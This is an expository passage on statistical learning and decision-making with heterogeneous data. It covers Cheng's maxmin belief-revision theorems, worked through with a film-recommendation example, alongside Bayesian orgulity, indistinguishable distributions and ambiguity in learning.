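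If 70 percent of a very long sequence of signals are a, Ann considers this frequency about 9,900 times as probable under A as under B, and she becomes almost certain of A. The frequency is outside Bob's range, and his uniform distribution makes it equally probable under both states, so he concludes that the signals are uninformative and stays at 2/3. If the frequency is 72 percent, Bob becomes almost certain and Ann stays at 1/3. Their beliefs differ by about a third or more at every possible long-run frequency. Before the first signal, each is at least 99 percent sure that they will learn the true state and that the other will not.

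Both learn the long-run frequency, so they make the same predictions about future signals. They disagree about the state because more than one state could have produced that frequency.

The two people in this example still disagree even when the ranges are extremely narrow and close together. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that arbitrarily small changes to any model in which people would agree can leave them in substantial disagreement, though not every small change does. In a standard version of the problem, agreement fails if the doubts about signal frequencies have thick tails, like those of a Pareto distribution, and survives if they have thin tails, like those of a normal distribution. Even when agreement eventually fails, the two people's beliefs can stay very close for a long time if their doubts are small. They diverge only once the sample is large enough to estimate the signal frequency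 so precisely that the probabilities each person gave to unlikely frequencies matter.

A person may be unsure which state a signal favours, so seeing more signals a can lower her confidence in A. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of a university president who must decide on a promotion and has heard that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. Three articles there by the candidate impress her, and five would impress her more. At 2,000 articles, she would start to doubt what she had heard about the journal.

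## What losing the truth does to decisions

The platform in the film example needs to know how viewers respond so that it can decide how to promote the film. It has a set of possible processes but no probabilities for them. One way to choose is the maxmin rule, which Gilboa and Schmeidler set out in 1989. Under this rule, the platform finds the lowest expected payoff of each option across the processes in its set, then picks the option whose lowest expected payoff is highest.

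A learner who follows this rule can always ignore the data and apply the rule to her whole possible set. Cheng calls the result the benchmark decision, which is the same whatever the data are because the observations are independent. The learner can also use the data to narrow the set and apply the rule to what remains, which gives a revised decision. Both decisions are cautious, but Cheng compares them by their true payoff, the expected payoff under the true process. A revision passes Cheng's test for a class of choices if the revised decision's true payoff is never below the benchmark's and is sometimes above it.

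### Promoting the film

Suppose a strong recommendation has a payoff of 2 if a viewer likes the film and −1 if not, while a mild one has payoffs of 1/2 and 0. If the viewer likes the film with probability p, the expected payoffs are 3p − 1 and p/2 respectively, so the strong recommendation is better when p is above 0.4.

Without data, the worst case for both recommendations is p = 1/3, where the strong one earns 0 and the mild one earns 1/6, so the platform chooses the mild one. Now suppose the true probability is 1/3 and the platform applies maximum likelihood to a large sample. It then rejects 1/3, because the rivals can be fitted to each past response. The lowest remaining probability is 3/5, where the strong recommendation earns 4/5 and the mild one earns 3/10, so the platform switches to the strong one. Its true payoff falls from 1/6 per viewer to 0.

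More data make this worse, because maximum likelihood then rejects the truth more often. The average loss per future viewer is about 0.09 with 30 past viewers, about 0.12 with 300, and practically the full 1/6 with 30,000.

The empirical distribution method, which keeps the processes whose average marginal is close to the observed frequency, passes the test here. If the truth is 1/3, then from some point on the platform always keeps it and stays with the mild option. If the truth is one of the rivals, the platform eventually drops 1/3 and switches to the strong option, which raises its true payoff by at least 1/2 per viewer. With 300 viewers and a tolerance of 0.1, a wrong switch would require a like rate above 1/2 when the true probability is 1/3, which has a chance below one in 10 million.

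### The cost of dropping the truth

Cheng's first theorem concerns the simplest choices, between an uncertain option and a sure payment. Decisions about approving a drug or investing in an asset can take this form. If a revision drops the truth, then in at least one such choice the revised decision has a lower true payoff than the benchmark.

Cheng treats the truth as retained if its distribution over future observations is one of the remaining processes' distributions or a mixture of them. Including mixtures makes no difference to a maxmin learner, because an average of expected payoffs cannot be below the lowest of them. Since only future observations matter, a learner may be wrong about every past viewer and still retain the truth. In this sense, maximum likelihood retained the truth in the two-class example.

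The proof constructs a harmful choice. After maximum likelihood has dropped 1/3, every remaining process gives the next viewer a like probability of at least 3/5. The platform can take either a sure 1/2 or a bet that pays 1 if the next viewer likes the film. Before the data it takes the sure 1/2, because the bet's worst case is 1/3. Afterwards the bet's worst case is 3/5, so the platform takes the bet, which is worth only 1/3 under the truth. In general, if the truth lies outside a closed convex set, a flat surface separates them and corresponds to a bet and a sure payment x. The bet is worth more than x under every remaining process and less than x under the truth. Since the original set contained the truth, the bet's worst case was below x before the data, and the learner would have chosen x.

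The theorem guarantees only that such a choice exists. If the strong recommendation had a payoff of −4 for a dislike instead of −1, the platform would still choose the mild one even after dropping 1/3, and the error would do no harm. But a learner who revises her beliefs before knowing which choices she will face cannot count on the error being harmless.

Data can also harm a Bayesian who maximises expected payoff. In Cheng's 2022 version of the two-class example, the learner chooses between a sure 0.55 and a bet that pays 1 if the next viewer likes the film. Under her prior, the bet is worth 0.625, so without data she takes it, and its true expected payoff is 0.6. The data make her almost certain of the wrong class, so she values the bet at about 0.45 and takes the sure 0.55.

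### Choices that depend on one quantity

Keeping the truth is enough for improvement if the payoffs of all options rise and fall together. Cheng calls a choice monotone if every option's payoff is a fixed amount plus a non-negative multiple of one common payoff. The choice between the two recommendations is monotone because one has a payoff of 3 times the indicator of a like, minus 1, and the other has a payoff of 1/2 times the same indicator. Any choice between a sure payment and one uncertain option is also monotone. For monotone choices, Cheng proves that a revision passes the test if and only if it narrows the set and retains the truth.

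For the proof, let g be the expected value of the common payoff. Every option does worst under the process with the lowest g. Narrowing the set can only raise this lowest value, say from a to a′. If the learner switches, her new option must be better at a′ and no better at a, so its advantage over the old one grows with g. The truth is still in the set, so the true g is at least a′ and the new option is better under the truth. In the promotion choice, the platform switches to the strong option only when the lowest remaining probability is above 0.4, so the true probability is also above 0.4.

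Data can improve decisions even if the learner cannot find out the true process. In Cheng's coin model, if 60% of the flips in a long sequence are heads, the empirical distribution method gives a range of 0.4 to 0.8 for the probability of heads on the next flip, and maximum likelihood gives 0.52 to 0.72. Suppose the learner can bet on heads for a prize of 1 or take a sure payment, and she judges the bet by the lowest probability in her range. Without data she takes any payment above 0, since the probability of heads could be 0. With the empirical distribution method, she bets if the payment is 0.3, and her expected gain over the payment is at least 0.1. If the payment is 0.5, she takes it, although the bet may be worth as much as 0.8. With maximum likelihood she bets even when the payment is 0.5, and if the true probability of heads is 0.4, her expected loss is 0.1.

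Cheng also applies the theorem to contracts. A firm hires an agent whose expected output is productivity times effort and whose cost of effort is half of effort squared. The contract pays the agent a share β of output plus a base wage, which may be negative. The agent's best effort is β times productivity, so the firm's expected profit is β(1 − β) times the expected squared productivity, minus the base wage. The firm sets the base wage just high enough for every possible agent to accept. Its expected profit from any given contract therefore depends only on expected squared productivity.

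Suppose productivity lies between 1 and 2, and the agent's outside option is worth 0. Without data, the maxmin contract gives the agent all the output for a fee of 1/2, so the firm earns exactly 1/2. If past projects show that expected squared productivity is at least 3, the maxmin contract gives the agent 3/5 of the output for a fee of 0.18. The firm then earns at least 0.9, and 1.14 if every agent has productivity 2.

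Cheng shows that the result still holds when the payoffs are not multiples of one another, provided that the possible processes can be ranked so that each makes high outcomes more probable than the one below it, that every option's payoff increases with the outcome, and that the difference between any two options' payoffs moves in only one direction as outcomes rise.

### Including or removing the film

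The platform's second decision is whether to include the film in its recommendations at all. Including it has utility 1 if the viewer likes it and −1 if the viewer dislikes it. Removing it has utility 0 if the viewer would have liked it and 1 if not.

| Like probability | Include | Remove |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | −1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3/5 | 1/5 | 2/5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Worst case before the data | −1/3 | 0 |
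| Worst case after dropping 1/3 | 1/5 | 0 |

Without data, the platform removes the film. Suppose the truth is 3/5 for every viewer. With enough data, the empirical distribution method drops 1/3 and keeps the truth, so the platform includes the film. The platform's true payoff is then 1/5, but it would have been 2/5 if the platform had ignored the data.

Dropping 1/3 removes the worst case for including the film, but not the worst case for removing it, which is a future audience certain to like it. The like rate of 60 percent shows that nearly all past viewers had probability 3/5 of liking the film, but later viewers may still have probability 1. A platform that assumed all viewers were alike would have estimated 3/5 and removed the film, which is the better decision here. If later viewers were certain to like the film, however, that platform would earn 0 instead of 1 per viewer.

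The loss in this example disappears if the platform can randomise. If it shows the film to each viewer with probability 1/3, its expected payoff is 1/3 whatever the like probability. No other mixture has a better guarantee, either before the data or after the platform drops 1/3 as a possible like probability, so the data do not change its decision. Cheng treats such mixtures as additional options, but they do not always prevent the loss. In an example from the proofs, any distribution over three outcomes, A, B and C, is initially possible. The first option gives 2 for B and 0 otherwise, and the second gives −1 for A and 1 for B or C. The learner initially chooses the first option, which has a worst case of 0. If data rule out A, the second option has a worst case of 1 and she switches, since no mixture guarantees more. If the truth is that B always occurs, she now gets 1 instead of 2.

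Cheng proves that such failures are widespread outside the monotone class. For every narrowed set that still contains more than one process, there is a process in it and a choice for which the revised decision does worse than the benchmark when that process is true. Also, for any non-monotone choice between two options, if each option is better under some process and payoffs depend on finitely many future observations, there is a possible set and a truth-retaining revision that make the learner worse off. The restriction to finitely many observations excludes, for example, a choice between betting for and against the like rate converging in the long run. Every independent process gives convergence probability 0 or 1, so a revision that retains the truth either leaves the decision unchanged or makes it exactly right.

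### Improvement in every choice

A stronger condition on the revised set guarantees improvement in all choices, but only someone who already knows the truth can meet it. Cheng proves that the revised set, with mixtures included, must be the original set moved a fixed fraction α of the way towards the truth.

If the set has this form, the worst case of every option is α times its true payoff plus (1 − α) times its old worst case. A learner switches only to an option with a higher total. Since the option she leaves had an old worst case at least as high, the new one must have a higher true payoff. If the set does not have this form, the worst cases of some options move further towards their true payoffs than those of others. Cheng constructs two options for which the learner switches to the one whose worst case has moved further, although its true payoff is slightly lower. The second film choice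 is an example. When the truth is 3/5, dropping 1/3 raises the worst case for including the film from −1/3 to its true payoff of 1/5. The worst case for removing the film stays at 0, although the true payoff of removing it is 2/5.

With α = 1/2 and a true probability of 3/5, the required range for the next viewer runs from 7/15 to 4/5, and the platform correctly removes the film. If the next viewer's true probability is 1, the required range runs from 2/3 to 1, and the platform correctly includes it. The platform cannot determine from past responses which range to use, and if it knew the truth, it could act on that directly. A single revised set can therefore improve every choice under at most one process, if processes that differ only in past observations count as the same.

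A weaker guarantee holds for all choices as long as the learner retains the truth. The revised decision's true payoff is never below the benchmark decision's worst case. The true payoff is at least the revised decision's worst case over the remaining processes, since the truth is one of them. This worst case is at least as high as the benchmark's over the same processes, because the learner chose the revised decision as the maxmin option. Removing processes cannot lower the benchmark's worst case. In the second film choice, the platform earns 1/5, while the benchmark guaranteed 0. Maximum likelihood breaks the guarantee in the promotion choice, where the platform earns 0 and the benchmark guaranteed 1/6.

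Cheng (2022) also proves the converse, so a revision that drops the truth violates this guarantee in some choice. A learner who retains the truth would therefore never accept the benchmark's guaranteed payoff in exchange for giving up the data. This is a weak requirement, since the benchmark often earns more than its guaranteed payoff. In the second film choice, it earns 2/5.

### What the theorems assume

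Cheng's results require the true process to be in the possible set. Suppose instead that half of the past viewers had a like probability of 0.2 and half had 1, and that the next viewers have 0.2. The like rate approaches 0.6, so the empirical distribution method drops 1/3 and keeps the process with 3/5 for everyone. The platform chooses the strong recommendation and loses 0.4 per viewer, although it would have earned 0.1 with the mild one. It could not have detected the problem from the like rate. Its benchmark would also have fallen short of the 1/6 it seemed to guarantee.

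A second assumption is that the revised set depends only on the data and the original set, and not on the choice the learner faces. Without it, she could easily keep her true payoff from ever falling below the benchmark's by using the data in monotone choices and ignoring them in all others. But the platform would then rely on a probability of at least 3/5 that a viewer likes the film when deciding how strongly to promote it, and treat 1/3 as possible when deciding whether to remove it. In the removal decision, it would also miss a gain of 1 per viewer whenever future viewers were certain to like the film. Cheng's assumption is reasonable for someone who wants one set of beliefs for many decisions, and less so for someone who faces a single known choice.

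The results also depend on the maxmin rule. A common alternative, minimax regret, chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best option. Cheng gives a counterexample for this rule in the 2022 paper. A coin's probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, and the learner can take a sure 2/3 or a bet that pays 1 on heads. If she measures regret separately for each outcome, the bet's largest expected regret is 2/3, when tails is certain. The sure payment's is 1/3, when heads is certain, so she takes the sure payment.

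Data then narrow her range for the probability to between 3/5 and 1. The bet's largest regret is now 2/5 × 2/3 = 4/15, while the sure payment's is still 1/3, so she takes the bet. If the true probability is 3/5, she earns 0.6 on average instead of 0.667, even though her range still includes the truth and the choice is of the simplest kind.

The test favours the maxmin rule, although Cheng presents this result as a new reason to prefer it. It checks only whether the learner does worse than she would have done without data. In a choice between a bet and a sure payment, a maxmin learner who has narrowed her set of processes can only move from the payment to the bet, and only when the bet is better under every remaining process. A learner who minimises regret accepts a loss of 1/15 if the probability is 3/5 in exchange for a gain of 1/3 if it is 1, which someone who cares about missed gains may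 find worthwhile.

### Deciding before or after seeing the data

Before seeing any data, a learner can also choose a complete plan, with an action for each possible record, and judge it by its worst case. For a Bayesian with a single prior, this leads to the same actions as waiting for the data and then deciding. With a set of priors, the two approaches can differ, and economists disagree about which is better.

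Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, asks when conditioning on the data is justified. In Lim's example, a policy's effect in a study population is −2 or 2 with equal probability, and its effect in the target population may differ by up to 1. A signal indicates the right study effect with some probability, say 3/4. The learner also believes that the average difference between the effects in the two populations is zero. So if the expected target effect is −t when the study effect is negative, it must be t when the study effect is positive, for some t between 1 and 3.

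Before the data, a plan to approve the policy whatever the signal has an expected effect of 0 for every t, so a learner who breaks ties in favour of approval prefers it to always rejecting. After a bad signal, the expected effect is −t/2, with a worst case of −1.5 at t = 3. After a good signal, it is t/2, with a worst case of 0.5 at t = 1. The average of the two worst cases is −0.5, so by this measure she should always reject. A more accurate signal makes the average worse, and it reaches −1 when the signal is perfect. Her preference reverses because the worst cases use t = 3 after one signal and t = 1 after the other, although under her prior beliefs t is the same in both cases.

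Lim proves that conditioning brings in no such excluded beliefs if and only if the set of priors fixes the probabilities of the cases that data can distinguish, here the two study effects, and lets beliefs within each case vary independently of the other cases. Without the zero-average requirement, the learner's set has this structure, and always approving is worth −1 by either method. Lim recommends worst-case conditioning only for such sets, and shows that for them more informative data never lower the value that a conditioning learner expects from her decision. The theorem assumes that all the priors give the data the same probabilities. The film example violates this assumption, because the platform expects different like rates under a probability of 1/3 than under the rivals. The theorem therefore does not settle whether Cheng's learner should condition.

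In the second film choice, both approaches support using the data if the platform cannot randomise. Including the film if more than half of a large sample like it, and removing it otherwise, has a worst case of about 1/5, while always removing it has a worst case of 0. This better guarantee comes with a loss when the truth is 3/5.

Lim and Park (2026) argue in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* that plans made in advance have problems of their own. One of their examples uses a minimax-regret rule that Jörg Stoye derived for trials that assign each patient to one of two treatments by a fair coin flip. The rule picks the treatment with the larger surplus of successes over failures. If 550 of 1,000 patients recover on treatment A and 99 of 100 recover on treatment B, the surplus is 100 for A and 98 for B. The rule therefore picks A, although A's success rate is 55 percent and B's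 is 99 percent.

Lim and Park examine which beliefs would make this advice optimal. A minimax rule is the best rule for a Bayesian with a worst-case prior, and they prove that in this problem every such prior puts all its probability on success rates that differ by one particular amount, about 0.023 for a trial of this size. The observed difference is 0.44, with a standard error of 0.019. The example is extreme, because coin flips would almost never split 1,100 patients so unevenly. But in their simulations of coin-flip trials with 1,000 patients, the rule also rejects treatments that an ordinary significance test supports, most often when success rates are close to 0 or 1.

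Their other example involves partial identification. Two studies estimate a policy's effect, each with a standard error of 1. The true effect in the target population may differ from the first study's by up to 2 and from the second's by up to 1. The minimax-regret rule ignores the first study, so it rejects the policy if the estimates are 5 and −0.05. Yet subtracting the largest possible difference from the lower end of the first study's 95% confidence interval still gives a positive effect in the target population, 5 − 1.96 − 2 = 1.04.

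Lim and Park propose that the learner decide in advance which set of beliefs she will use after each possible record, and how probable each record is. She then chooses the plan whose worst-case payoffs after each record have the highest average. She will never want to change the plan, because it already contains the action she will prefer after each record. A maxmin learner who uses Cheng's augmented test follows a special case of this approach, in which she acts as if the truth lies in a confidence region. But the sets may come from any statistical procedure, including maximum likelihood. A platform that planned to use maximum likelihood in the promotion choice would never want to change its plan, but it would still lose 1/6 per viewer if the true probability were 1/3.

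## Whether the true model should be assumed recoverable

People who collect data often take for granted that enough of it would reveal the process behind it. That conclusion follows from four premises:

1. There is a true process, with a definite distribution for each observation.
2. The learner's possible set contains it.
3. Unlimited data would distinguish it from every other process in the set.
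4. The learner's method settles on it if the data distinguish it.

For a coin with one unknown probability of heads, the last three premises are easy to satisfy. The learner can consider every value from 0 to 1, the law of large numbers implies that enough flips will distinguish any two values, and the maximum likelihood estimate converges to the true value. With heterogeneous data, each premise can fail even if the others hold.

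The second premise fails when a learner fits one common probability to viewers who differ. The third fails in Cheng's coin model and in the urns with changing administrators, because the data fit more than one answer equally well. In the film example with a true probability of 1/3, the first three premises hold because the like rate distinguishes 1/3 from every other candidate. The fourth fails, but only for methods such as maximum likelihood.

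The second and third premises are also in tension, because a larger possible set is more likely to contain the truth but less likely to let the data single it out. The coin model had this trade-off in the choice of δ, the limit on how much the flips can differ.

It is therefore unwise to assume that the whole process is recoverable when each observation may have its own distribution. The average of the past marginals is recoverable, and so are features that the observations are known to share, if the data identify them and the method is suitable. Data on past viewers cannot confirm the further assumption that the next viewer will resemble them.

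### Identical or only indistinguishable

Some people reject the first premise, though it looks the safest. Höltgen and Williamson doubt that true distributions exist in social settings, and followers of de Finetti treat every probability as someone's degree of belief. For de Finetti's followers, "identically distributed" expresses a judgement of symmetry, not a fact about the viewers. A learner who sees no reason to treat one viewer differently from another considers the order of their responses irrelevant. By de Finetti's theorem, she then bets as if all the viewers shared one unknown probability.

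Epstein and Seo (2010), in *Symmetry of evidence without evidence of symmetry*, object that this makes her too confident. In their example, many different people toss the same coin. The learner believes the result depends on the coin and on the tosser's technique, which she understands poorly, and she knows nothing that distinguishes one tosser from another. Her evidence is symmetrical, so her beliefs should be exchangeable. But she also has little evidence that the tossers are alike, and a Bayesian with a single prior cannot express this in her bets. Treating each tosser's probability of heads as an independent random draw does not help, because only the average probability affects her bets, as with random sampling.

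Epstein and Seo are concerned with statistical practice in fields like economic growth, where studies typically correct for the known differences between countries and then apply one model to all of them. They cite William Brock and Steven Durlauf's complaint that no analyst can correct for every possible difference.

Peter Walley introduced the distinction between the two kinds of symmetry, and Epstein and Schneider (2003) had already shown in *IID* how bets can reveal it. Suppose a learner knows only that each of two coins has a probability of heads between 1/3 and 2/3. She can take a bet that pays 1 on heads then tails, one that pays 1 on tails then heads, or a hedge that pays 1/2 on either of these outcomes. She knows the same about both coins, so the first two bets are equally good to her.

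If she is sure that the coins are identical, with a common probability p of heads, each order has probability p(1 − p), so under the maxmin rule both bets and the hedge are worth 2/9. If the coins may differ, the worst case for heads then tails is a probability of heads of 1/3 for the first coin and 2/3 for the second, so that bet is worth only 1/9. The hedge is still worth 2/9, because that worst case is the best case for tails then heads. In Epstein and Schneider's model the hedge is worth 1/6, because they also let the second coin's probability depend on how the first one landed, which keeps the learner's plans consistent over time.

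A learner who prefers the hedge regards the coins as indistinguishable but not identical. A learner with a single prior who considers the two bets equally good cannot prefer the hedge, because its expected payoff is the average of the two bets' expected payoffs.

Epstein and Schneider call such coins "independently and indistinguishably distributed", a weaker condition than the usual i.i.d., and prove a law of large numbers for them. The learner is certain that in the long run the frequency of heads will stay between 1/3 and 2/3, but not that it will converge. It could swing forever, as it does with the doubling blocks. She learns nothing from the tosses because she doesn't know enough about how the coins differ to form a theory about it.

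Epstein and Seo's learner can learn about the coin by updating a prior over intervals, each containing the probabilities of heads that different techniques might produce with a given coin. She updates much as a Bayesian would, provided she never bets on a toss that she also uses as evidence, and she eventually becomes certain of one interval. If technique makes no difference and her prior allowed for this, she converges to the truth. But a frequency of 0.6 fits an interval from 0.4 to 0.8 as well as it fits the single value 0.6, so she cannot choose between them from the tosses alone. The interval she ends up with must depend partly on the frequencies she expected from each one beforehand.

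The problem in the film example remains even if we reject the first premise, because someone who denies that viewers have true probabilities can still count likes. If a third of the next 3,000 viewers like the film, the strong recommendation earns nothing in total and the mild one earns 500.

### Certainty of convergence

Bayesians have another reason to expect recovery, since Doob's theorem makes them certain in advance that their beliefs will converge to the truth. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) treats this certainty as a defect. Convergence is easy for a learner estimating a coin's bias. But if a repeated experiment has infinitely many possible outcomes, most priors fail to converge to the truth for most hypotheses, in a topological sense of "most", and the learner is still just as certain of success.

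Belot also reports a rule of thumb among statisticians that a prior giving some weight to every region of the hypothesis space is usually enough for consistency if the hypotheses have finitely many parameters, but not if they have infinitely many. Processes with a separate probability for each viewer have infinitely many parameters.

Belot's main example is a learner who sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and must judge whether it is periodic, meaning that one block repeats forever. Each such sequence is an extreme case of a heterogeneous process, because every observation has probability 0 or 1 of being a 1. Weatherson (2016), in *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*, gives a suitable prior. It puts half its weight on fair coin flips, which almost never produce a periodic sequence, and half on periodic sequences, with less weight on longer blocks.

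After the digits 01001001, this learner gives probability 0.8 to a periodic sequence, because 010 seems to be repeating. If the next digit is 1, the probability falls to about 0.004. If those nine digits then repeat until there are 22 digits, it rises to about 0.94. An opponent could make the learner change her mind infinitely often by breaking the pattern whenever she thinks the sequence is periodic and repeating all the digits so far whenever she doesn't.

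Belot proves that every open-minded prior, meaning one whose verdict no finite data can settle for good, fails on some sequences, and that these sequences are typical. The remaining sequences form a "meagre" set, which is a standard topological notion of a negligible set. A meagre set is a countable union of sets, each such that any finite record can be extended until no further continuation falls in it. Yet the learner gives the typical sequences probability zero. Belot objects that Bayesianism does not let her think she might fail. He does not object to the failure itself, since every open-minded method fails on typical sequences.

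The two-class example shows a similar problem without using topology. The learner is just as certain of success, yet it fails on an ordinary process.

Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, reply that Belot's standard is self-defeating. In a topologically typical sequence, the frequency of 1s never settles but keeps returning to values near 0 and near 1. A learner who had to give every meagre set probability zero would be certain of these swings in advance, and no data could change her mind. Even someone who believes that a coin is fair violates the standard, because the sequences with a limiting frequency of one half form a meagre set. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, answer that Belot never endorsed conditions this strong and that a better version of the argument is available. Cisewski and colleagues show that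 topology is a poor guide to what a learner should expect, but this does not help the learner in the two-class example.

Their positive proposal, which is more useful for heterogeneous data, is to judge a Bayesian's modesty by whether shared evidence would bring her into agreement with others. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that two Bayesians who agree about which events have probability zero are each certain that their predictions will converge. People who disagree about those events can each give the others' opinions a little prior weight. In the two-class example, a small weight on the truth was enough to correct the learner, and that weight could come from somebody else's suggestion. But this protects her only against possibilities that somebody has proposed, and nobody can list them all when every viewer can have a separate probability.

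Adam Elga's 2016 reply concerns countable additivity, the rule that the probability that one of an infinite series of mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. Without this rule, a Bayesian need not be certain of success. Elga's example, as Cisewski and colleagues reconstruct it, is a heterogeneous coin. Its probability of heads is 9/10 up to some flip and 1/10 afterwards, or the other way round, and the learner gives each version probability 1/2. She is certain that the switch will happen, but gives probability zero to its happening at any particular flip.

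While 90 percent of the flips are heads, the observer correctly concludes that the long-run frequency of heads will be 1/10. After the switch, heads become rare, and she becomes almost certain that it will be 9/10. Elga considers this an example of humility because she can expect to be misled. Cisewski and colleagues disagree, because at every stage she is certain that the switch is still to come, so she thinks her current answer is probably right.

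They have the stronger argument. The learner goes wrong because her prior prevents her from ever noticing the switch. Suppose the coin started with a 9/10 chance of heads and she gave each flip a 1 percent chance of being where it switched. Three tails after ten heads would then make the odds about 9 to 1 that the switch had already happened. Gong et al. extend the criticism to Nielsen and Stewart's proposal, showing that the supposedly modest beliefs in both proposals can be deceptive, meaning that they converge to certainty in a false hypothesis.

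Weatherson accepts Belot's argument against a single prior and uses a set of priors instead, each updated by Bayes' rule. The learner succeeds only if, from some time on, every prior in the set is on the right side of one half. Each prior may eventually get there even if there is no time by which all of them have. The same gap appeared with the thermometers of unknown precision.

For the periodicity question, Weatherson constructs a set that is open-minded and whose members all give the learner at least an even chance of failing. This proves only that the two properties are compatible. Weatherson concedes that no rational person would hold these beliefs, that the set is modest about just one question, and that its modesty disappears once a block has appeared twice and begun a third time.

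Sets of priors suit heterogeneous data, but using one can make a learner too cautious to learn. Weatherson describes a set that contains every equal mixture of the fair coin with a prior that assigns probability 1 to periodicity and gives each periodic sequence some weight. After a million 0s, some priors in the set still give periodicity an extremely low probability, because they gave the all-zero sequence almost no weight at the start. A learner who uses this set never becomes confident that the sequence is periodic.

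*Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2022) argues that Belot's worry largely disappears when learning from a large but finite number of observations. This helps little with heterogeneous data, because in the two-class example a finite sample is enough to mislead the learner.

### Agreement without truth

A learner who gives up on recovering the true process can aim for something weaker, such as having different priors, whether held by several people or by one, lead to the same predictions. Marinacci and Massari illustrate when this happens with a learner who believes she is drawing with replacement from an urn that is either one third or two thirds white. Someone secretly changes the urn between draws so that the colours repeat the sequence white, white, red. All her priors come to favour two thirds, and their predictions agree, although the colour of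 every draw was fixed in advance.

If the draws alternate between white and red instead, the two hypotheses have equal likelihood after every second draw. At those points, a prior with equal weights gives white a probability of 1/2 on the next draw, and a prior with weight 3/4 on the whiter urn gives it 7/12, however long the sequence runs.

Massari and Newton (2020), in *When does ambiguity fade away?*, show that the disagreement fades if every probability strictly between 0 and 1 is a candidate. The priors must form a compact set and have continuous, positive densities, and the frequency must stay away from 0 and 1. They assume nothing about the true process, and the frequency need not converge.

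Learners can agree in this way and still predict badly. In the example where blocks double in size and the probability of a like alternates between 0.2 and 0.8, one learner starts with a uniform prior over a common probability, and another starts as if she had already seen nine likes and one dislike. After ten blocks, or 1,023 viewers, they predict a like with probabilities of about 0.600 and 0.603, but the true probability for the next viewer is 0.2.

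### Sets and incomplete hypotheses

A learner can also aim for a set that contains the true process, as in Cheng's methods. In the model of *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and non-vanishing ambiguity* (2016), the learner keeps every prior whose expected log-likelihood is close enough to the highest. A "stubbornness" parameter sets how close is enough. A more stubborn learner keeps more priors, and her ambiguity shrinks less.

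Reporting a set of answers is more honest than giving a single answer that the data do not support. But the size of the set depends partly on a number the learner must choose, like δ in the coin model. And even a correct set can lead to a worse decision than having no data, as it did when the platform decided whether to include the film.

Another approach is to look for a hypothesis that is true but incomplete, such as "each viewer likes the film with probability 3/5 or 1." Suppose the platform treats this as one claim instead of 2³⁰⁰ separate patterns for 300 viewers. It can then use the like rate to establish that claim against the claim that everyone has probability 1/3, even though it will never find out which pattern is true.

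*Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025) develops a theory of learning with incomplete hypotheses, though without probabilities. In each round, the learner predicts a set of labels, and each hypothesis allows a set of labels. The prediction is correct if it includes the actual label and the true hypothesis allows every label in it. The learner therefore cannot avoid mistakes by always predicting every label. Suppose the true hypothesis is that weekend viewers always like the film and weekday viewers may like or dislike it. Predicting "like or dislike" is then correct on a weekday but a mistake on a weekend, even though the viewer likes the film.

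Depending on the class of hypotheses, the smallest number of mistakes that a learner can guarantee not to exceed over N rounds either stays below a fixed number, grows roughly like √N, or grows in proportion to N. Over a million rounds, √N is 1,000, so mistakes become rare in the second case but not in the third. The same three cases arise in "apple tasting", where the learner finds out whether she was right only when she predicts 1. Related research on multi-armed bandits and reinforcement learning, in which a learner chooses actions and observes rewards, uses hypotheses that each give a set of probability distributions, which is closer to the film example.

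This approach still needs a true hypothesis among the candidates, so it still depends on the second premise. An incomplete hypothesis is easier to get right, because it has to be correct only about what it excludes, but it gives the learner no expectation about the rest. If she learns that weekday viewers may like or dislike the film, she still cannot tell how many of them will like it or whether promoting it to them is worth the cost.
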